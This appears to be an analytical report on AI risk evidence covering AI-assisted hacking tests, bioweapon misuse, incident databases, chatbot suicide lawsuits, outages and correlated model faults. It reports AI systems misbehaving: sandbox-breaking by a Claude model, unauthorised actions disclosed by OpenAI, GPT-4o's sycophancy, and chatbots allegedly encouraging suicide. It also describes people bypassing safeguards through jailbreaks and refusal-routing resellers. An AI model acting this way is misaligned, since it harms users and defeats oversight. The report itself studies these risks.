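GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that its true success rate on this network is above about 78 per cent. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the model attacked the same network each time and benefited from the same setup error. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate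 evaluation on real software and hardware, in which the model succeeded on 39 per cent of hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded on none of the most difficult ones.

The low price may matter more than the perfect score. Suppose real defences stopped 99 attempts out of 100. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 and succeed about 10 times. The total harm could be large, but it would come from many separate break-ins rather than one decisive output. A single run would dominate the expected harm only if it hit something like a power grid or software that many institutions share. AISI tested whether attacks could gain control of one company's research systems and did not measure damage.

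One successful biological attack could kill millions, but there is still little evidence that AI makes success more likely. The evidence of AI's hacking ability is strong, but it doesn't show that one successful run would cause a catastrophe.

### Who would try, and with what

A test shows what a model can do for someone who sets out to use it, which may differ greatly from how people use it in practice. Some evidence of actual use comes from Anthropic's September report, which described five cases of working scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic could not say that the scientists intended harm or that anyone would have made a weapon. It chose the cases from activity it had detected among its own users, so they cannot show how common such use is, but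 they show that the people seeking this kind of help aren't all amateurs.

That also weakens the objection that an attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well as advice. This is a serious obstacle for a lone beginner, but a government already has laboratories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes for offensive biological and chemical weapons. These programmes already employ scientists, so basic instructions would add little. They would gain most from a model that could replace experts they lack, which is why the CB-2 judgement matters so much here.

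The objection about materials is weak in cybersecurity, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and access to a model. Intent does not seem scarce either. The NCSC wants Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and thinks China is highly likely to have the intent, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. Even this forecast does not extend to a collapse.

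Safeguards are a better reason to discount the test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get round its cybersecurity rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. A long attack also needs many answers, so one may not be enough. AISI had removed all these obstacles for the $168 run.

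A refusal may also send the user to another company's model. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller whose system sent requests to a rival's more permissive model whenever Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

Providers have even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that these models trailed the best closed ones on cybersecurity tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, although this comparison predates the latest jumps in ability. Open-weight models may match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If they do, one company's safeguards will protect the public only until open-weight models catch up with its own.

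### One filter for everyone

Even when safeguards hold, everyone they protect depends on them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is widely available and has stricter safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. A filter and a vetting process, both run by one company, are therefore largely what keep the public from getting the stronger model's help with dangerous biology.

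Anthropic can change that filter for all of Fable's users at once. It launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut those blocks by about 85 per cent to spare legitimate users, while still blocking virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If it were wrong, any user who looked could find the same gap, and the victims could include people who have never used an AI system.

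This is shared dependence, but adding providers, the usual remedy, can make it worse. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and each company's filter has a 1 per cent chance of a serious gap in a given year. An attacker needs only one gap. The chance that at least one filter has a gap is 9.6 per cent if the filters fail independently, but 1 per cent if all ten companies use the same filter. The public is therefore safer if the companies share one good filter, although a hospital that needs any one model to be working is much safer with ten independent providers.

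That advantage could shrink, because a filter used by everyone would attract more attacks, as Nagaraj and Lee argue about widely used models in general. In this example, the shared filter is still safer unless the extra attacks raise its yearly chance of a gap from 1 per cent to more than 9.6 per cent. But a gap in it would let in every attacker at once. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, the number of attackers let in matters less than whether any gap exists. That number could matter a great deal for smaller attacks, because their damage adds up and hundreds of them might arrive in the same week.

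## Incident counts, lawsuits and company figures

Trials and simulated attacks measure what people could do with AI. Evidence of harm that has already happened comes mostly from news reports and lawsuits, plus a few figures AI companies publish about their users.

### Mostly fakes and fraud

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harms and near misses involving AI. Its editors combine reports about the same event into one numbered entry, as Booth explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). The news site Cybernews sorted 346 entries for 2025, according to TechRound. Deepfakes (fake audio, video or images) featured in 179 entries and fraud in 132. Since 107 entries involved both, 204 (59 per cent) involved at least one of the two. Cybernews considered 37 entries the most severe, all involving violent or unsafe content, including dangerous advice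 from chatbots.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives a higher total of 362 for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The editors often add events months or years after they happen, so two counts for the same year may differ because they were made at different times.

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), who edits the database, sorted the 109 entries added between February and April 2026 into categories. He did the same in the next roundup for the 148 entries added from May to July. The table merges some of the smaller categories.

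| Kind of incident | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
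| Police and other public bodies | 7 | 8 |
| Jobs, prices, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 |

None of these categories is for shared failures, so the few in the database appear under other headings. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic during a system failure in Wuhan and stranded some passengers, Atherton listed the event under vehicles and robots.

Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify the whole database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents. The share that stems from a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The tracker also reports that people caused about half of all incidents intentionally, and that malicious use, mostly fraud, is the largest category. The researchers consider their classifier about as reliable as a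 human expert, but they warn that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

Output-level harm is therefore far ahead by number of reported events. But the records are much less informative about shared dependence, because they often don't identify the AI system. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to Booth. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reports name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the fake. Most of the 346 entries for 2025 named no tool. If a gap in one company's safeguards had enabled fifty of these scams, the database might still list them as unrelated frauds.

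### Fourteen fakes from Kosovo

Atherton warns readers not to treat the category counts as frequencies. Atherton noticed reports of faked media around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without them, the political category would have shrunk from 16 entries to 11 instead of growing to 25.

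According to an analysis by the AI Incident Database, political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes may also affect which incidents journalists cover. A Florida woman losing $15,000 to a scam that used a copy of her daughter's voice makes a better news story than small errors in ten thousand credit scores.

The entries also vary widely in size. In an earlier roundup, Atherton listed a fraud that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedish investors and another that took about $1,080 from the owner of an Indian play school. Each counts as one entry, as do all the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced, which by one estimate numbered 6,700 an hour.

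Some of the largest entries are shared failures. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. In both cases everyone affected relied on the same system, but each failure counts as one entry, the same as a single fake photograph.

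Counting victims instead would give the loss of a Discord account the same weight as the loss of someone's savings. It could also make an ordinary fraud look like a correlated failure. The 5,000 Swedish investors, for example, were victims of one set of deepfake advertisements, but they did not depend on the AI that made the advertisements.

### The OECD's automatic count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects reported AI incidents. Its monthly count rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, and Help Net Security reports a figure of 435 at the start of 2026.

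The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor classifies news events. A news service supplies events with AI-related tags. One OpenAI model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software repeats this sorting on the individual news articles, and a third model merges entries that seem to describe the same event. The larger model receives only the events that the smaller one keeps, so it cannot recover a real incident that the smaller one discards by mistake.

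On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had outages at the same time. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* covers all four services and thousands of users in a single entry, which counts the same as an entry about fake photographs of two South Korean actors on a date.

Even that one entry fits the rules poorly. Under the OECD's definition, an incident involves injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A language model wrote the entry's explanation, which counts losing access to a chatbot as a harm in itself. A different model, or the same one on another run, might have excluded the outages.

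Other events count more than once. OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's live list, had two entries dated 1 December 2026 that covered AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government. One also included AISI's test of OpenAI's models on a simulated network. The software classified this combined entry as an incident, although the test harmed no real company. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries, so a long-running story can inflate the total.

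The list contained about 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December. The hazards included a forecast of a worldwide collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit, so the total includes predictions as well as harms.

The rise from 92 to 324 reflects a real increase in news coverage, but it is weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous per user. ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022, and by October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. It also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events since, so part of the rise could come from the change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 OECD study, avoids some of these problems by comparing each of 14 themes' share of the coverage. It found that themes such as synthetic media and child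 safety rise and fall relative to one another, but a theme's share of the news can grow even while the harm shrinks.

### Two estates, two lawsuits, one event

Lawsuits over chatbots give far more detail than database entries, although each begins as one side's account. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions.

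OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and blames misuse of the product. The company says he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he had asked for help ignored him (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The full chat logs are not public, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of them.

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raine case and several others to proceed together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. In the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the judge declined to include one case for the time being, which may explain the difference.

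The coordinated cases all concern GPT-4o, and the court found that they raise common questions of law and fact, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. Each death is a harm from individual outputs, but if the plaintiffs are right that GPT-4o's design reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, the deaths also have a common cause, which makes the cases hard to classify. The deaths happened on different days in different families, so only someone who compared the cases could have noticed the pattern.

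Lawsuits are no easier to count than news events, because one incident can lead to several suits. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed both cases to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

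In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight states have the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The filings are therefore not eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

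OpenAI also disputes that the law applies to it. In cases over a 2025 mass shooting in Florida, it argued in October that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A month later, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

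The coordination order and the Soelberg ruling determined how the cases would proceed, but neither decided whether ChatGPT caused a death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle an earlier suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, so that case will not establish whether the chatbot caused the death. The underlying facts may also be in dispute. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a man who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had already dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence.

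### 1.2 million people in a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

This is an estimate of distress among users and does not show how much harm ChatGPT causes. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour, just as most callers to a crisis line are in distress before they call.

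The estimate is also sensitive to small errors, because such conversations are rare. Suppose the true share were 0.05 per cent, and OpenAI's detection method caught all of those users but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others. The measured share would still be about 0.15 per cent, even though the real number of people was 400,000. The method could also miss people who hide their intentions. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people will appear in many weeks.

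About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it first. The number of deaths among users therefore cannot show what the chatbot did, though a log in which it encourages someone is still evidence about that person's death.

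If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, far more than the lawsuits describe. A 1 per cent reduction would prevent about as many deaths, but no journalist could identify the people saved. Lawsuits could look much the same in both cases. A better test of ChatGPT's effect would compare self-harm among similar users who happened to talk to different versions of the model. OpenAI is much better placed than outsiders to run it.

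AI companies have begun to publish more about their models' failures. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to report misbehaviour such as unauthorised actions even when it harms nobody, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. None of the first six cases had significant consequences. Such reports can reveal a fault before it harms anyone and makes the news, but outsiders still depend on what the company notices and discloses. Laws in the European Union and California also require developers to report incidents, though Booth notes that they cover only the most serious ones.

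### Ten thousand missed interviews

Suppose many employers screen applicants with the same model, and a fault in it lowers one group's chance of an interview from 20 to 19 per cent. A million applications from that group would then lead to 10,000 fewer interviews. No rejected applicant could tell that the fault was responsible, because 80 per cent would have been rejected anyway. The harm could be larger than that of many recorded frauds, yet it might never be reported in the news.

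Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that some harms, such as the erosion of privacy and rights, are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm. Such harms are sometimes recorded. One entry in Atherton's summer roundup concerns an allegation that Kalibrate's pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. An individual driver would hardly notice a few extra cents. The database lists the incident under June 2022, about four years before its editors added it.

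But a lack of reports doesn't show that hidden harm is large, because there would also be no reports if the model had raised the group's chance of an interview to 21 per cent or left it unchanged. The model may also have replaced recruiters who were more biased than it is. Someone who claims that unreported shared errors outweigh the recorded scams and deaths needs to measure those errors, as Toups and colleagues did when they tested commercial systems for joint failures.

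Large effects are also easier for anyone with the right records to detect. If the fault halved the group's chance of an interview, from 20 to 10 per cent, a comparison of about 200 applications with the fault and 200 similar ones without it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the fall from 20 to 19 per cent would take about 25,000 of each. A single employer may not have that many, but a vendor that screens applicants for hundreds of employers probably does.

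## Outages and withdrawals of widely used AI services

People notice within minutes when a chatbot stops answering, but they may not notice for years that a hiring model has deprived one group of 10,000 interviews. Outages are therefore the easiest shared failures to study, although their causes often remain unclear.

### Three services in one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began to fail within 80 minutes of one another. The table gives Pacific times from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The last column, from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, shows the peak number of US complaints to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services.

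| Service | Began | Resolved | Company's explanation | Peak complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue | about 1,400 |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at a Memphis data centre | about 1,200 |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 am | 9:55 am | A routing error | more than 35,000 |

ChatGPT had the shortest outage and by far the most complaints, so the number of complaints probably reflects how many people use a service more than how badly it failed. Anthropic and OpenAI both described their problems as "elevated errors", which means some requests failed while others went through.

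Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's routing error to the end of Claude's incident. But OpenAI put a fix in place at about 8:17 am and later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The worst of the overlap may therefore have lasted little more than half an hour.

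The OECD entry for that day also lists Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that Google had not acknowledged any Gemini incident and that its cloud service history showed none.

### Who else was in Memphis

SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to users of Grok, which it makes, and to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It did not name these partners, but Anthropic is one of its tenants. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May, according to which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centres. By October, Anthropic had committed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

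The Memphis outage could therefore have caused the problems with both Grok and Claude, which began seven minutes apart, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic did not blame an outside supplier, although six days earlier it had publicly attributed a different problem to an "upstream cloud provider", as Notebookcheck points out. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would not necessarily stop Claude, though it might leave too little capacity for all users. Claude's errors seem to have started before Grok's, but a difference of a few minutes proves little because companies' status pages often lag behind what users experience.

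ChatGPT's outage needs a separate explanation. Some people on the social network X suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would be contagion rather than a common cause. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when the AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity after a surge in requests while ChatGPT and Claude were down, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. But Perplexity was small compared with ChatGPT. If a service with 100 units of traffic fails, a tenth of its users are enough to double the traffic of a rival with 10 units. If two services with 10 units each fail instead, the service with 100 units gains only a fifth more traffic even if all their users move to it.

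A routing error can also overload ChatGPT, even without new users. OpenAI describes an earlier incident in which a configuration change sent too much of the website's traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and people could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. New users and a routing error can both contribute to the same outage, since extra visitors would make the overload worse.

The timing could also be partly a coincidence. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT was unavailable for about 8 hours in the 90 days to early September and Claude's website for about 13. If these hours came as separate two-hour outages at random times, four for ChatGPT and six for Claude, the two services' outages would overlap about once every five or six years. If outages occurred only during American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, they would overlap about once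 every 16 months. A coincidence is therefore believable for ChatGPT, but less so for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other and had computers in the same place.

### Where the backup runs

Duke University's IT office offered staff and students both Claude and OpenAI's models, and on 3 September it reported problems with both. According to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the office confirmed at 2:33 pm Eastern time that the OpenAI services were working again, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had declared the incident over.

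A second provider protects customers well if its outages are independent of the first provider's. If Claude and ChatGPT failed independently for 13 and 8 hours every 90 days, both would be down at once for less than 3 minutes in that period, on average. A Claude customer who could switch instantly would lose those 3 minutes of service instead of 13 hours. A 93-minute overlap in one morning equals about eight years of joint downtime at that rate.

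To know whether this protection is real, the customer has to know what the two providers share. Someone who chose Grok as a backup for Claude could have read in SpaceX's filing that Anthropic was renting capacity from Grok's owner, but could not tell which Claude models ran in Memphis or whether Anthropic could quickly move their work elsewhere. These arrangements might also change after the customer checked them. Either side can end the May agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and Anthropic's commitments to SpaceXAI more than doubled within months.

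The outage itself didn't reveal much either. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when several providers fail together without a clear cause, customers can't judge how likely it is to happen again. Few customers can demand an explanation, though financial supervisors have some power over suppliers they consider critical.

Even an independent backup needs preparation. Software written for one provider's interface will not switch to another automatically, and the second model may lack the right permissions or the history of the task. Ticong suggests briefly removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. A company that pays for a second subscription but has never tried this may not have a working backup.

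### From 6 bad days to 51

Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, has tried to measure whether outages are becoming more common. It analysed 3.72 million US complaints about four AI services and two cloud providers over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a major disruption on each day that a service received more than 10 times its median daily number of complaints. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft's Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

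The definition exaggerates disruption at a fast-growing service. Ookla used one median for the whole period, and Claude had almost no complaints until the middle of 2025. Suppose a service's median is 50 complaints a day, but by the end of the period it has grown so much that an ordinary day brings 400. Any day with more than 500 complaints then counts as a major disruption, even though 500 is only a quarter above normal.

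The definition can have the opposite effect for a large, established service. ChatGPT had only two major disruption days in early 2026, but it accounted for four of the five days with the most complaints about any AI service in the whole study. It received about 68,000 complaints on one of those days, 2 December 2025.

Growth does not explain all of the increase in disruptions. The three services other than Claude had 12 major disruption days in early 2026, at least twice as many as a year earlier. Claude was also unreliable at the time. Anthropic reported that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, was available about 99.05 per cent of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls this substandard for business software and puts the lost time at about 20 hours. By early September,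 90-day availability had improved to 99.5 per cent, or about 11 hours lost.

Ookla's figures show how often users complained about each service, not how often services failed together. If Claude had 39 bad days out of 90 and the other services' 12 bad days fell at random, about 5 of those 12 would coincide with one of Claude's. Complaints also don't show how long an outage lasted, as NoCode.tech notes, and people sometimes blame the wrong service. On 3 September, Downdetector received around 500 complaints about Gemini, but there was no confirmed outage.

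### Faults at home and upstream

In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, argues that AI is a "deeper single point of failure than cloud alone". An AI service can fail because of its cloud supplier or because of the AI company's own mistakes, so there is good reason to expect AI services to be less reliable than the clouds they run on. Using a second AI provider protects customers against mistakes inside one AI company, but not against a cloud failure that affects both providers.

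OpenAI caused several of the outages it has explained. On 4 March 2026, an internal system ran a large batch of queued jobs at once, which left too little capacity for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also describes a configuration update that prevented one of its services from retrieving users' data. Engineers reversed the update, but a separate, undetected bug in the deployment system led to a second disruption. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes describes three Claude incidents within two weeks in spring 2026, each with a different cause. In one, the models were working normally but nobody could log in. None of these faults would have affected a rival, except through users who switched to it.

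On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure supplier's network maintenance failed and disrupted OpenAI's traffic in one region. The supplier's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). Some users had problems for 6 hours and 42 minutes, far longer than in the March incident. Any other AI service that used the same supplier in the same region could have failed at the same time.

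### An order at 5:21 in the afternoon

Customers can also lose access to a model that is working properly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

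Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9:59 that evening, software that called them received an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Whether or not the order was justified, an attempt to prevent harmful outputs led to a failure shared by all the models' users. Backup copies and spare data centres could not have helped, because the order covered the models wherever they ran.

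Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the suspension cost customers, though FutureSearch forecast its effect on Anthropic's own valuation and stock-market plans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the likely burdens on companies, which might have to find every internal tool that called the models, redirect it, and work out whether foreign employees could reach a restricted model through an automated system.

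The disruption was probably modest. Customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, automatically moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8 and claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that they had no downtime. Cosmic has an interest in advertising this, and the claim doesn't show whether the older model did the work as well as Fable 5.

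The same backup would have been much less useful in September, when Opus 4.8 was one of the models with elevated errors. Keeping an older model from the same company protects a customer against an order that covers only the newest one, but not against a failure of the company's computers. A rival's model would have been a good alternative in June, but it might not be if a future order covered every American model above some level of ability.

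A similar order could come when customers are much more dependent. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors such restrictions could recur. It also reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using all of Anthropic's models. An agency under such an order cannot fall back on an older Claude model.

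### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

The best-known example of how much damage a common cause can do is a faulty update to security software, not a failure of a language model. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers an update that made the software try to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed their computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

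CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, less time than any of the three AI services took to recover on 3 September. The damage lasted much longer because many crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

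How long a fault lasts is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. When ChatGPT comes back after two hours, most users can carry on. A fault in an AI agent with permission to change a company's records could be more like the CrowdStrike failure. If a bad update made such agents corrupt records at thousands of companies, withdrawing the update would not repair the records. A second provider would help little, just as a second security product would not have restarted the crashed computers.

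### A bad week by chance

Failures that come close together may still have separate causes, as the three Claude incidents in spring 2026 did. So many organisations are large enough to make the news that some weeks will have a cluster of outages by chance. If 500 organisations each had a newsworthy outage once every three years, independently of one another, an average week would have about three, and about one week in five would have at least five. Chance is a weaker explanation for the three AI services that failed on the morning of 3 September, because there are far fewer AI services whose outages would make the news.

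Outages at separate organisations can share a cause. Suppose many organisations hurry to repair a newly discovered software flaw, and some make mistakes that cause outages. The outages would be correlated even though each organisation made its own mistake. Timing alone would not prove the connection, so investigators would have to trace each outage to a hurried repair.

### When everyone switches at once

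Most AI outages so far have been mild compared with the CrowdStrike failure. They have typically lasted half an hour to a few hours, users have noticed them immediately, and customers with a tested backup could keep working through at least some of them. The main reported harm has been lost working time.

That could change if organisations lose the ability to do certain work without AI. A pharmacy whose staff still check drug combinations themselves can manage for a morning without its AI model. If it has cut staff because the model does the checking, patients will wait for medicine or receive it unchecked during the same outage. Some of CrowdStrike's customers took days to recover, and an AI outage of that length would exhaust the spare capacity even of organisations that had kept some.

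Customers who prepare for outages by setting up automatic switching to another provider could also cause that provider to fail. Suppose the largest provider handles 60 units of traffic, while its closest rival handles 30 and has capacity for 40. If the largest provider fails and a sixth of its traffic moves to the rival, the rival has just enough capacity for the extra 10 units. If half of the traffic switches automatically, 30 extra units arrive within minutes, and the rival's own customers may lose service too. Customers can reduce this risk by reserving capacity in advance or by keeping a smaller model on their own computers, as Notebookcheck recommends. The smaller model will give worse answers, but a surge in other customers' traffic won't overload it.

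## Faults carried by every copy of a model

A model that is running normally can also fail many people if every copy has the same flaw. The harms then come from individual outputs but have a common cause.

### One file on every server

Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds. A provider runs many copies of this file at once. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024), said that every server running Claude loads the same unchanging file and uses exactly the same software.

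Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and so to treat its replies as "more like policies than individual choices". Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or careful, so Claude should answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. A mistake in such a policy affects everyone who sends the message.

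Anthropic also gives scale as a reason Claude should rarely act on its own judgement, for example when it seems to have discovered a fraud. Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. A model that tends to mistake honest managers for fraudsters could accuse them at hundreds of companies, many more than a single accountant with the same tendency could.

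Copies with the same weights share tendencies, but they don't always behave the same way, because their outputs are partly random and users give them different prompts. Suppose one new model in ten has a flaw that makes it mishandle a certain request 80 per cent of the time, and the other nine never mishandle it. Before anyone tests a new model, the chance that a given copy will mishandle the request is 8 per cent. Once one copy has done so, the chance for the next copy is 80 per cent. The correlation between any two copies is 0.78. This correlation makes the flaw dangerous, but it also lets a developer learn a lot about every copy by testing one.

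### A thumbs-up for flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

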